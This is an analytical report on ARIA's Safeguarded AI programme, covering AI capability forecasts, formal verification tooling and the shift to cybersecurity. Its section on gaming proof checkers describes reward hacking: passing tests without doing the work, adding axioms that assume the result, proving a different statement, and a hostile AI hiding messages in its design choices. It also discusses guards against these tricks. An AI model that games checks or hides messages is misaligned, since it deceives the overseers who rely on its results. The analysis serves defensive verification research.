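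Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent time horizon. A gain of 14 points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and a gain of 16.4 points would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. This conversion comes from METR's own results, so it can't confirm them independently. The index does show that progress extended well beyond METR's tasks.

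Progress may have accelerated again after ARIA's decision. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that, by October, the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gave METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the public report, so outsiders can't judge how convincing it was, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) noted. If METR is right, the surprises that persuaded Dalrymple came during the earlier, slower period.

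### Has AI automated a day of research work?

Dalrymple made one checkable forecast. In January 2026 he told *The Guardian* that by late 2026 AI systems would be able to automate the equivalent of a full day of research and development work, and that this would speed up AI progress further.

The forecast came true early on METR's tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, although the confidence interval started at five hours. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview passed eight hours more clearly in May.

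The record inside OpenAI is less favourable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, so the agents still failed at nearly two thirds of them. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed the kinds of task they gave to agents as the models improved.

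The contrast is sharper when Naam requires an 80 per cent success rate. He calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizon he derives from the Epoch index is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of this gap arises because METR measures hours using human testers who come to each task with little background. A researcher who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, so a task of 12 METR hours could take that researcher as little as 72 minutes. Naam argues that this can't explain the whole difference, and METR has found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

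The forecast has therefore come true for self-contained software tasks, but by October 2026 it had not for an OpenAI researcher's ordinary day of work, at least if "automate" means succeeding more than half the time. Dalrymple didn't specify a success rate, so he could reasonably say he meant an easier standard.

### Build or wait?

The award would have run for 24 months. ARIA could pay for its research or wait for general models to acquire the same skills. If the time horizon doubles every d months, over that period it grows by a factor of

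2^(24/d).

A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. At the slower rate, GPT-5's 138 minutes would become about 25 hours, or roughly three working days. At the faster rate, it would become about 147 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

The result is very sensitive to d. Increasing d from four months by 10 per cent gives a factor of 44, and decreasing it by 10 per cent gives 102. Even the lower factor implies that the models available at the end of the award would have been far better than those at the start.

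Suppose the organisation took a general model from January 2026 and spent a year training it for the programme's work, and this made its horizon on such work four times as long, which is two doublings. If the horizon of general models doubles every seven months, they catch up after 14 months, two months after the specialised model is ready. If it doubles every four months, they catch up after eight months, four months before the specialised model is ready.

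This calculation favours waiting, but it assumes that the organisation would train only one model. Most of the year might go into finding a good training method, which the organisation could then apply to each new general model. If each application took three months, general models with a four-month doubling time would improve by a factor of about 1.7 while the organisation worked, so its own version would still come out 2.4 times ahead each time.

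Speed alone didn't justify cancelling the award. ARIA also needed to believe that AI companies would train their models in these skills anyway, so that a specialist's method would add little. Dalrymple believed this. He said in the interview that the companies were "eager for new, challenging tasks" to train their next models on, and that a set of verification tools and examples could supply those tasks.

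The time horizon can't settle that point because METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The programme needed AI that could learn from engineers how a grid behaves, decide with them what counts as safe, and find a proof about a neural network, and some of these tasks are much more like METR's than others.

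### Proving a given statement

Checking an action against a specification was one of the cancelled area's four objectives. In the purest form of this task, an AI system receives an exact statement and has to prove it. This suits reinforcement learning, a current training method in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that succeed, because a computer can check every attempted proof. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the recent gains in coding and mathematics to the same advantage. Dalrymple noted in the interview that a proof checker also makes cheating harder, because it leaves no untested cases to exploit.

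The best early results came from specialised systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert and colleagues, 2025). AlphaProof works in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a small program can check. It trained on some 80 million formal problems, which the researchers had used a language model to produce from about a million informal ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a second system solved a fourth. Together they reached silver-medal standard, but the systems took up to three days on a problem, and people had translated the questions into Lean by hand.

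In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), Ren and colleagues used a general model to break theorems into smaller steps and a specialised model to prove them. They then used the completed proofs for further training. The resulting system proved 88.9 per cent of the problems in the test set of miniF2F, a collection of competition and school mathematics, but only 49 of the 658 in PutnamBench, which draws on a difficult undergraduate competition.

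These systems are good precedents for the kind of adapted model that ARIA's £18 million would have bought. They were still well ahead of ordinary models when ARIA opened the award, but the advantage did not last. In *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), published in January, the Numina team gave the general-purpose Claude Opus 4.5 a set of tools for working in Lean, and the model proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition without special training in proof. This is the best piece of evidence for Dalrymple's prediction, and it appeared within a few months of the cancellation.

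Competition problems have short statements that are known to be provable, while a statement about a power grid would be much longer and may be false. Still, general models can now do most of what a specialist prover could do in 2025.

### Producing verified software

Verified software is a harder test because the AI system has to write both a program and a proof that it is correct. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave general models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs that provably met them. The best success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the routine reasoning to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model usually has to write more of the proof itself.

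The researchers published these results in September 2025, around the time ARIA cancelled the award. They also found that the best score on an older set of Dafny problems had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. ARIA could therefore point to rapid improvement in general models without special training, but these models still failed most of the Lean tasks. Dalrymple's statement that capabilities were coming online "soon" was a forecast, and models were still some way from meeting it for verified software.

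Most of the specifications in that benchmark describe small programs, and the evidence on large programs mostly concerns ordinary software. In v2.0, Ammann supported a claim about the speed of AI programming by citing MirrorCode, a test that Adamczewski, Rein and colleagues published in April 2026. In that test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that the researchers estimated would take human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks.

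MirrorCode shows that a general model can sustain a long project, but not that it can verify the result, because matching an existing program is different from proving that a program is correct. The existing toolkit also defined what the new one had to do, whereas an engineer who wants a safe grid controller has no finished example to copy.

### Writing the right statement

World modelling, in which AI assistants were to help engineers describe a system formally, was the objective least like an ordinary proof contest. A proof can be flawless even when the statement it proves describes the system incorrectly.

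An operator might want a guarantee that no power line ever carries more than its rated current. A controller could satisfy this by disconnecting every customer. The proof would pass, and the operator would have to notice that the specification didn't require the controller to supply electricity. A more capable prover would make this problem worse in one respect, since it could find such loopholes faster.

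Ye and colleagues (2025) tested these skills separately in *Verina*, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. In their first published results, the best general model wrote correct code for 61.4 per cent of the tasks. It wrote sound and complete specifications, which accepted every correct result and rejected every wrong one, for 51 per cent. It proved only 3.6 per cent of the programs correct in a single attempt.

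In mid-2025, proof was by far the weakest of the three skills. The later results in Lean suggest that this has changed, and the *Verina* scores are now too old to show the limits of current models. But models can improve at proof more easily than at writing specifications, because a proof checker can immediately confirm whether a proof works. *Verina* judged each model's specification against a good one that the researchers had already written. In a new application no such specification exists, so people who understand the system have to judge the model's version themselves.

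The same problem arises even in pure mathematics. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi mentioned a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but had not examined it. Lean could check that the proof was valid, but mathematicians would still have to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier.

METR's November 2026 update gives indirect evidence that such judgement still lags. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Designing a test, like writing a specification, requires deciding what matters and expressing it precisely. OpenAI's agents showed a similar weakness. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but, iXBT reported, only 29 per cent of those that involved building environments for training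 or testing models.

None of these tests used a power grid or any other system ARIA had in mind, so the comparison is rough. The tests show that general models can help draft specifications, but not that the models can be relied on to get them right. Ammann's v2.0 reading list includes a March 2026 paper in which Lahiri calls the formalisation of human intent a "grand challenge".

### Coherent probabilities and certified controllers

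Of the four objectives, coherent reasoning has the least public evidence that general models can meet it. The cancelled team was to train a special network for it, but a general model could instead write and run an ordinary simulation. The probabilities would all come from one calculation, so they would be consistent with each other. A good programmer, human or AI, seems easily able to write such a simulation. But a simulation only estimates the probabilities and doesn't put sound bounds on them. No published test seems to show a general model meeting this objective for a system as complicated as a national grid.

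The case that frontier models can replace the cancelled team is weakest for policy training, which meant producing a controller with certified limits on its risk. Researchers can already do this on a small scale with specialised methods. In *Compositional policy learning in stochastic control systems with formal guarantees* (2023), Žikelić and colleagues trained several neural networks to steer an agent safely through parts of a simulated nine-room environment, where chance affects every move. They trained a certificate with each network, then combined the parts into one controller with a guaranteed minimum probability of reaching its goal safely.

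Scaling this up is difficult because the certificate has to be checked under every possible condition. A common method divides those conditions into small cells and checks each one. If each variable's range is split into 100 intervals, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells and one with ten has 10^20. A power grid has thousands of variables. More intelligent AI doesn't reduce the number of cells, but it might find a better way to split the problem into parts and prove each one separately.

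In May 2026, Ammann wrote in v2.0 that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and described learned certificates as a promising alternative. A general model might now be able to write the training code for such a system, but no published result appears to show one producing a certified controller for anything close to the industrial systems in ARIA's original plan. Of the cancelled team's four objectives, this was the one that would have delivered the programme's first working example, and ARIA gave it up before there was any substitute.

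## What is the verification toolkit now meant to do, and how far has it got?

ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the machine-learning organisation into the tooling area, and the toolkit's purpose also broadened. The toolkit was originally meant for AI that controls physical systems such as power grids. In the November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said he now wanted it to cover software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and "more informal knowledge".

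He did not define informal knowledge, but Ammann later listed uses in v2.0 that seem to fit the term, such as models of the climate or a whole economy. Scientists often disagree about what causes what in such systems. She suggested that tools might check these models for consistency, since nobody can prove them correct.

Dalrymple gave two reasons for the wider scope. Software projects show results sooner than projects involving physical plant, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly. AI systems were also starting to do long research and development tasks on their own, and he wanted people to be able to oversee that work.

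Ammann now expects AI agents, meaning language models that carry out long series of actions, to use the toolkit more than people do. Large numbers of these agents would write programs, models and proofs, while people would decide what to ask for and review the most important parts. She wrote that the extra money would widen the toolkit's scope and speed up its delivery. By May 2026 ARIA had committed the whole tooling budget, but its published pages don't show how much of the £18 million went to each of the area's four parts.

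### Theory

The theorists still have to define one language that can describe almost any system. A model of an industrial gas supplier, for example, has to combine pressure in a customer's tank that changes continuously, trucks that either arrive or don't, and demand that is partly random.

Ammann wants as few restrictions as possible, so a system may have infinitely many possible conditions, and describing one may take infinitely many numbers. She requires only that the conditions form a σ-compact space, one that a countable list of compact pieces can cover. On the number line, a piece is compact if it is closed and bounded. The line itself is σ-compact because the intervals [−1, 1], [−2, 2], [−3, 3] and so on cover it.

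The theorists must also show how to combine proofs about separate parts. In "assume-guarantee" reasoning, each proof shows that one part will behave as required if its neighbours meet stated assumptions. Suppose one team proves that the tank never runs out as long as a truck comes at least every three days, and another proves that the probability of a longer gap in any year is at most 1 per cent. The tank can then run out only in a year with such a gap, so the teams can conclude, without needing to understand each other's models, that the probability of it running out in any year is also at most 1 per cent.

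In a mid-2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple said people often mistake such a model for a simulator. It is meant to answer questions such as whether the probability of three hurricanes at once can be proved to be below 1 per cent. Neural networks could still help with the calculations. The equations for fluid flow, for example, are short but very hard to solve, whereas it is easy to put a proposed solution into them and measure how far it fails to satisfy them. A neural network could therefore propose the solution without anyone having to trust it. The proof would still have to show that a small mismatch in the equations means a small error in the answer, which isn't true of every equation.

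On its programme page, ARIA describes the intended result as a single definition about as long as a dissertation. This definition should state exactly what each expression in the language means, how to join models, and how to store them so that a computer can compare versions. Ammann compares the most ambitious outcome to the relational model of data that Edgar Codd published in 1970, which became the basis of SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

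### Infrastructure

Existing proof software suits people who work on a few files at a time. In Lean, a mathematician writes a proof in a text file, and version-control software such as Git tracks changes line by line. Ammann wants something closer to a database, because she expects many AI agents to work simultaneously on proofs that could be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

Suppose a car park has ten charging points that share a 100 kW connection used only for charging. A scheduler, one small component of the car park's software, gives each car an equal share of the power, rounded down to a whole number of kilowatts. The specification requires the total to stay at or below 100 kW, whatever the cars request.

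The toolkit would store the scheduler, the specification and the proof as linked objects, each a tree of meaningful parts such as a sum, a limit or a list of cars. An agent could ask which proofs depend on the 100 kW limit and get an exact answer, whereas searching text files for "100" would miss some uses and return irrelevant ones. The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* attributed the programme's interest in version control to the same aim of not reducing important specifications to plain text.

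Now an agent tries to improve the scheduler by giving more power to cars that request more. It does this on its own branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main design unchanged. If car i requests r_i and all the requests add up to R, the car's share is

s_i = 100 · r_i / R,

rounded to the nearest kilowatt. (If nobody requests anything, nobody gets anything.) The agent then submits the change. An ordinary database can refuse an entry that breaks a simple rule, for example a negative age. Ammann wants proof checking to work in the same way, so that the database can refuse a change unless it comes with a valid proof.

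The agent can't supply a valid proof here, because rounding can push the total over the limit. If six cars make equal requests, each share is 16.67 kW. The scheduler rounds this up to 17, and the total is 102. The toolkit returns this case to the agent as a counterexample. The agent changes the scheduler so that it always rounds down. Writing ⌊s⌋ for s rounded down, and n for the number of cars, it can now prove that

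⌊s_1⌋ + … + ⌊s_n⌋ ≤ s_1 + … + s_n = 100,

and the checker accepts the new scheduler. The rest of the car park's safety argument depends only on the total staying within 100 kW, so the checker doesn't need to go through it again.

A rejection won't always come with a counterexample. The checker only finds that a step of the proof doesn't follow, which may mean the component is faulty or the agent argued badly. Finding an input that breaks the specification takes a separate search, which can fail even when such an input exists. Counterexamples are therefore valuable, and Ammann wants the database to make them available to agents for their next attempt. She wants the same for learned certificates, such as a neural network trained to serve as a Lyapunov function.

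Merging two agents' work is harder than checking one change. Suppose a site has ten charging points and one agent guarantees every car at least 6 kW. Meeting that guarantee takes at most 60 kW, so the agent can prove that the new rule is safe. Meanwhile, another agent increases the number of charging points to twenty. This is also safe under the old scheduler, which would give each car a smaller share when more cars are charging. But if both changes go ahead, twenty cars need 120 kW, which is over the limit. Git could merge the two edits without reporting a conflict if they are in different files. The planned system would identify the limit that the combination breaks and keep a record of both branches, so that other agents could see what had gone wrong.

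Such conflicts will be common because each agent would work on its own local copy of the database and send its changes to the others later. Agents would not have to wait for a central server, but a change that is valid in one copy could clash with a change in another. Ammann also wants the checker to handle many proofs in parallel and to run close to the language model, possibly on the same machines, so that an agent quickly gets the result of each attempt.

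She acknowledges that most of these ideas already exist. Databases can copy changes between machines, version-control systems can manage branches, and proof assistants have small trusted checkers. She is betting that engineers can combine them in a system designed for AI agents. Reusing existing ideas makes each part less risky, but the combination has no track record.

### Human–AI interaction

Someone reviewing the car park's software would need to ask whether 100 kW is the right limit, but would not have to read the proof. If the building's heating uses the same electrical connection and sometimes draws 20 kW, the cars can overload the connection even when the scheduler meets its specification.

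The interaction teams have to build tools that help people notice such things. Their software should help an engineer turn an informal requirement into a formal one, draw out knowledge the engineer has never written down, and look for hidden assumptions and awkward cases. For the car park, it might show the operator a cold evening with all ten points in use. These teams are also responsible for the original plan's check on incoming measurements.

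The cancellation changed which systems people would work with. In its original call, ARIA asked for interfaces between people and the systems that the infrastructure and machine-learning teams would build. Ammann now wants a small group of people to be able to direct and audit a much larger number of general-purpose agents. These agents may work far faster than the people can read, so the software must draw their attention to the few decisions that need it.

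HASH leads this part of the programme. Vilkinsons, its chief executive, says the company is studying how people and agents write and audit specifications together, for example through a product called Brunch. Ink & Switch, a research lab that develops software for collaboration, is working on interaction and infrastructure. Its *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI* describes a 30-month project whose goals include GAIOS, an operating system in which people and language models work together on safety-critical tasks.

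### Sociotechnical integration

The social scientists still have to work out how affected people can agree on an acceptable level of risk. For example, a hospital and a factory on the same grid may disagree about blackouts. The teams are looking for bargaining formulas that turn conflicting preferences into a compromise, and Ammann wants these to work even when the preferences are only partly known.

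A proof must also be useful to people who didn't produce it. An insurer who receives a proof about the car park's scheduler needs to know that it applies to the version running there, but the supplier may want to keep the code secret. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let the supplier convince the insurer that the code has a certain property without revealing the code.

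The teams also have to consider how institutions can stay accountable once they rely on such systems. Ammann's standard for success is that the specifications come close to what the affected public would endorse after reflection. This is much harder to measure than whether a checker works.

### Is a proof checker harder to game than a set of tests?

AI companies often train models by rewarding them when their code passes tests. A model may then learn to pass the tests without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The faulty scheduler would pass tests with two to five equal requests and fail only with six. In the interview with ARIA, Dalrymple argued that a trusted proof checker is much harder to exploit because the model has to prove that its code is correct in every case.

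ARIA would release the toolkit as open source, with examples such as a verified firewall, to encourage AI companies to train their models on it. Their next models would then be better at using the tools, making the tools more valuable to everyone else.

The argument is right about untested cases, but a model can cheat in other ways. It might add an axiom that assumes the result, use Lean's programming features to interfere with the checking, exploit a faulty proof-writing routine, or prove a different statement from the one it was given. *SafeVerify*, a script for checking Lean submissions, guards against several of these. In *Updates* (2026), the developer GasStationManager recommends keeping the required statements in a separate directory and comparing every proof against them. The developer also runs a registry where human experts can sign off the statements.

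Careful engineering can prevent most of these tricks. If people fix the statement and the permitted axioms beforehand, a model can cheat only by exploiting a bug in the checker, and the checker is small enough to inspect.

Engineers can't fix a badly chosen specification in the same way. Rewarding a model for valid proofs about the scheduler doesn't encourage it to mention the heating. If the model also writes the specification, the reward encourages it to choose one that is easy to satisfy. Ammann accepts this point, writing that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

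This can still be worthwhile. The scheduler's specification is a single inequality, which a person can examine more easily than a long program. The benefit shrinks when a specification is nearly as complicated as the system it describes. Dalrymple's larger ambitions would require much more auditing. On The Cognitive Revolution, he imagined many thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists working with AI to audit a formal description of scientific knowledge about the Earth.

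Dalrymple also described a stricter rule for an AI that might be hostile. If a specification allows many designs for a face mask, the AI could hide a message in its choice of design. People would add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as preferring the smoothest shape, until the AI could prove that only one design is best. He guessed that this is possible for tasks that make up 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. The rule would stop the AI from hiding anything in its answer, but people could still specify the wrong mask.

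The plan to have companies train on the toolkit has two further problems. First, according to the newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, getting models to write Lean was seriously difficult, partly because their training data contained little of it. A new ARIA language would start with far less. Second, companies can already train on Lean, so they have little reason to wait for ARIA's tools unless these offer something Lean lacks, such as a way to reason about physical systems.

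Dalrymple's later advice also fits badly with the plan. According to the podcast's show notes, he urged laboratories in 2026 to stop using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer marks the model's answers. Training on a proof checker is one example. In the interview he objected that a model trained only to pass tests learns to pass them by deception. A sound checker makes such deception much harder, so he could consistently make an exception for proofs, but he would also need an argument about specifications.

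### What the teams have produced

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that ARIA had so far funded mostly theory. Outsiders had no world-modelling tool to try yet, although people had started to write one. He expected "some useful tools at the end of 2027" and said this was on track.

The main theoretical result was to be a thesis, due in September 2026. The mathematician John Baez, who knows many of the researchers but chose not to join the programme, described the plan in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) on his blog, Azimuth. David Jaz Myers, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write 300 pages on how the whole system works. No public copy appears to be available, but this is weak evidence of a delay, because the team may finish the thesis some time before publishing it.

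Baez also reported that Dalrymple had recently separated all but a few of the teams from the main project and left them free to pursue their own research, a change ARIA did not mention in its interview a week later. Many teams had been developing their own mathematical languages, and Myers was supposed to combine them all, which Baez thought "would be a huge job". In the main project, one group would now build software for programming with category theory, the branch of mathematics behind the common language. Myers would develop a general theory of how to build systems from smaller parts, and others would work on example applications.

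ARIA was widening what the toolkit should do while reducing the number of theories it drew on. Baez, who apologised in advance for any errors, gave no reason for the reduction. ARIA may have chosen the best approach after a broad first round, but this suggests that combining all the teams' work had proved too difficult or too slow.

ARIA's notices are compatible with his account. When Ammann became director in early 2026, ARIA said that the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would not change. Teams outside the main project could have kept their grants without having to fit their work into the shared language. By August 2026, ARIA had marked 7 of the 22 theory projects as closed, without saying whether they had ended early or finished as planned.

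Dalrymple said that the programme's proof assistant was on GitHub, a code-sharing site, at a very early stage. He described it as a decentralised database that checks proofs as many agents build them. Developers would eventually be able to call it from Lean, and it would accept proofs that Lean had already checked, so anyone using those proofs would have to trust Lean as well. The show notes call it Kolm, but they have a question mark in place of a link, and the automatic transcript has a gap wherever he says the name. A web search does not turn up a repository for it, so its name and progress are hard to confirm.

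More public information is available about a similar project called Geolog. In April 2026, Owen Lynch, one of the researchers Baez expected to build the core software, gave a talk on Geolog's goals and mathematics titled *An introduction to the geolog project*. Ink & Switch lists Geolog among its goals and describes it as a way to store shared, auditable data with encrypted copying between users. Kolm could be a new name for Geolog, a part of it or a separate program, but there seems to be no public explanation of how the two are related.

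An early prototype, also called *Geolog*, is available from Obsidian Systems. It lets a user define a mathematical theory and query examples of it, and according to its introduction, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote almost the entire project. Working notes stored with the code describe it as "Not a database", with only toy examples and unfinished Lean proofs. The name and purpose suggest a connection with ARIA's Geolog, but this is an inference, and the prototype may not reflect the current software.

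Some smaller tools work. Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that the Topos Institute demonstrated how to build models in CatColab, its software for drawing and combining them, at a programme meeting in August 2025. That November, Ink & Switch gave its first public update on GAIOS in *Tenfold*. Vilkinsons says that Petrinaut, HASH's browser-based editor and simulator for models of concurrent processes, also contributes to the toolkit.

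As of 9 September 2026, the most recent public work was three posts in a notebook that Ink & Switch hosts for the programme. One develops a modelling language step by step and applies it to an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. Another explains why supply chains are a good place to try the programme's methods. The third introduces alifib, an experimental programming language and proof assistant in which every program is a diagram. Anyone can run alifib in a browser.

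With these tools, the teams have moved beyond pure theory, at least in places. But none appears to combine the features Ammann described, such as shared storage, merging and compulsory proofs, and no published test shows a fleet of agents using them on a large system.

### A delay, or a schedule overtaken by events?

Dalrymple's statement that the work was on track largely matches the timetable ARIA gave machine-learning applicants in 2025. By mid-2026 the theory had not officially slipped, and the software had slipped by at most four months.

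This is poor evidence of a serious practical setback in the tooling work, although dates are easier to keep with most of the theories removed from the main project. Ammann promised a wider scope and faster delivery, but only the wider scope is visible so far. The extra £18 million doesn't seem to have brought the dates forward.

AI advanced faster than the original schedule allowed for. When Dalrymple proposed the underlying plan in 2022, he expected it to take 5 to 10 years, which meant finishing between 2027 and 2032. He recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that many people thought this absurdly optimistic, and that Connor Leahy, the head of an AI safety company, had predicted 30 to 60 years. By 2026 Dalrymple thought even his own dates were too late for the plan's original purpose of keeping people safe from extremely dangerous AI. He said the technology would already have had to be ready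 for that.

ARIA has partly adapted to this by no longer making the application teams wait for the toolkit. Ammann describes the tooling work as a set of long-term bets, while the application teams are to use current AI and verification software. This protects them if the toolkit is late, but the programme may end before the toolkit's intended users have tested it much. ARIA's funding stops at about the time Dalrymple expects the first useful tools, and in May 2026 Ammann still listed their later maintenance as an open question.

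## Why did the applications move from power grids and supply chains to cybersecurity?

In early 2026 ARIA dropped the second phase of its applications work, and in May it offered £20 million for software with mathematically proven security. This reversed an earlier decision, since ARIA had deliberately left verified software out of its original call.

### The original applications

ARIA opened the applications call on 7 August 2024, with £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects lasting 12 to 15 months. It wanted product developers who would design AI tools for a particular industry, and also potential customers who would explain what they needed.

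ARIA used seven selection criteria, several taken from Dalrymple's thesis. It also asked for problems that came in different sizes, so that a team could start with a few power stations and work up to a national grid. The system had to be predictable in principle, which ruled out cases where a tiny error in the starting measurements would ruin the forecast. Applicants needed data free of systematic bias, or a plan to deal with the bias.

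Verified software suited the method well, as ARIA acknowledged, because a program's specification often does not need a separate model of the physical world. ARIA excluded verified software because AI researchers already thought it possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission is to change people's minds about what is possible or valuable.

The nine pilot teams' models and specifications were also meant to be test problems for the rest of the programme. One team, SAILS, led by Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, HASH's technology chief, studied the supply of medicines. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of their processes, and identified the most promising uses for the programme's methods. ARIA doesn't name those uses in its summary, but it says the team is working with industrial partners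 on tools to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

### The cancelled second phase

Each team in the second phase was to build a proof of concept and then a product. The call gives the budget as £8.4 million in one place and £8.2 million in another. ARIA hoped that by 2028 at least one operator would be using such a product in its normal work.

ARIA was due to decide on the second phase in early 2026, after reviewing the pilots' results. Instead, at about that time, it announced that there would be no second call. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, which under the original call was March 2026 at the latest. ARIA was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress, but its programme page doesn't show whether any team received one.

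Nothing in the notice suggests that the pilots had failed. But ARIA hasn't published an assessment of the nine projects, so mixed results could have made the decision easier.

Cancelling the machine-learning award had also created a practical problem, because the second-phase teams were supposed to use prototypes from both the tooling and machine-learning areas to speed up their work. By early 2026 the machine-learning area no longer existed, and the tooling area was not due to finish its software until late 2027. ARIA didn't list this among its reasons, but according to its notice, it reviewed the applications after redirecting the machine-learning work. General-purpose AI might have filled part of the gap, although nobody had yet shown that it could produce certified controllers for industrial systems.

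### Faster feedback

Dalrymple said in his interview with ARIA that software projects give faster feedback than physical ones, and the timetables support this. The pilots took up to 15 months to prepare for building a product, while ARIA's new cybersecurity teams are supposed to build, verify and test something every eight weeks.

A software team can copy its product onto a test machine and let people attack it immediately. A team with a new grid controller would have to test it in simulation, persuade an operator to connect it to real equipment, and then wait for the rare conditions in which it might fail.

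However, researchers in the best-known earlier verified software project, described below, needed 16 months to prepare their first secure drone for testing. ARIA's eight-week cycle will only work if AI has made proofs much faster to produce.

### Easier attacks

Dalrymple also argued that general-purpose AI was helping more people carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and that protecting critical computer systems was therefore part of protecting the public from AI. The evidence for this has since become much stronger.

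In its May 2026 call, ARIA cited Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. The model also found flaws in the core of Linux that let an ordinary user take complete control of a computer.

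Anthropic was reporting on its own products, but Mozilla's ratings provide some outside confirmation. The two reports appeared in March and April 2026, too late to have influenced Dalrymple in November. He was relying on earlier signs, and the later results suggest that he read them correctly.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Ammann supports this in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which she wrote for SoTA Letters in 2026 to attract applicants. But she argues that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, while defenders also have to install each repair on old systems that can't easily be switched off. Each repair also fixes only one flaw, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found.

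An incident in October 2026 illustrates the problem with relying on repairs. AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and on 22 October governments and companies around the world took sites offline to protect them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days later the UK government announced plans that included AI tools for finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The incident supports ARIA's claim of urgency, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have verified software as large and old as PHP in time.

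ARIA also made an economic case. It cited a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020. It estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, or £1.5 to £2 trillion a year, comes from "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to a computer and exploiting faults in its code. ARIA claimed that a robust solution would be worth at least £1 trillion. These figures describe the size of the problem, but the programme's eight projects could directly prevent only a small part of it. Most of the cost comes from other methods, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password.

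### Would dangerous AI stay out of public hands?

In its 2026 notice, ARIA said it made the change because rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI is AI that people can use for both good and harmful purposes.

The original demonstration depended on this hypothesis because it was meant to show AI companies another way to make money from their most powerful models. With a chat service, customers can ask the model for almost anything, and the company relies on the model to refuse dangerous requests. Under the gatekeeper plan, the company would keep customers from using the model directly and would instead use it to make narrow products, such as a certified grid controller. If those products earned enough money, the company would have less reason to give the public access to the model.

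This would reduce the danger only while the public had no access to an equally capable model. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a chatbot, a certified grid controller doesn't stop them. The original applications still made economic sense, since the controller could save the grid operator money, but they could no longer serve as an example to companies of how to keep dangerous AI away from the public.

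ARIA didn't say whether "openly available" meant a model anyone could use through a chat service or one whose weights anyone could download. The evidence from 2026 is different for each meaning.

For chat services, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.6, which could find serious flaws in Firefox, to the general public. But developers have since restricted the strongest cyber capabilities. In September, OpenAI decided to limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Companies can evidently withhold a dangerous capability while selling the rest of the model, which is close to the outcome hoped for in the original plan.

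Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give ARIA a better argument. They follow the leading closed models by some months, and a developer who has published a model's weights can't take them back or prevent users from removing the model's safeguards. If the delay is nine months, restricting a closed model gives defenders about that long to prepare before the public can download a model with the same capability.

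"Falsified" was therefore too strong a word in early 2026, and the later restrictions on Astra show that at least part of the hypothesis was still plausible. ARIA had stronger grounds for saying that such restrictions were unlikely to last long enough. That weaker claim still supports moving to cybersecurity, since a delay is most useful to people who spend it making software harder to attack.

### A verified firewall

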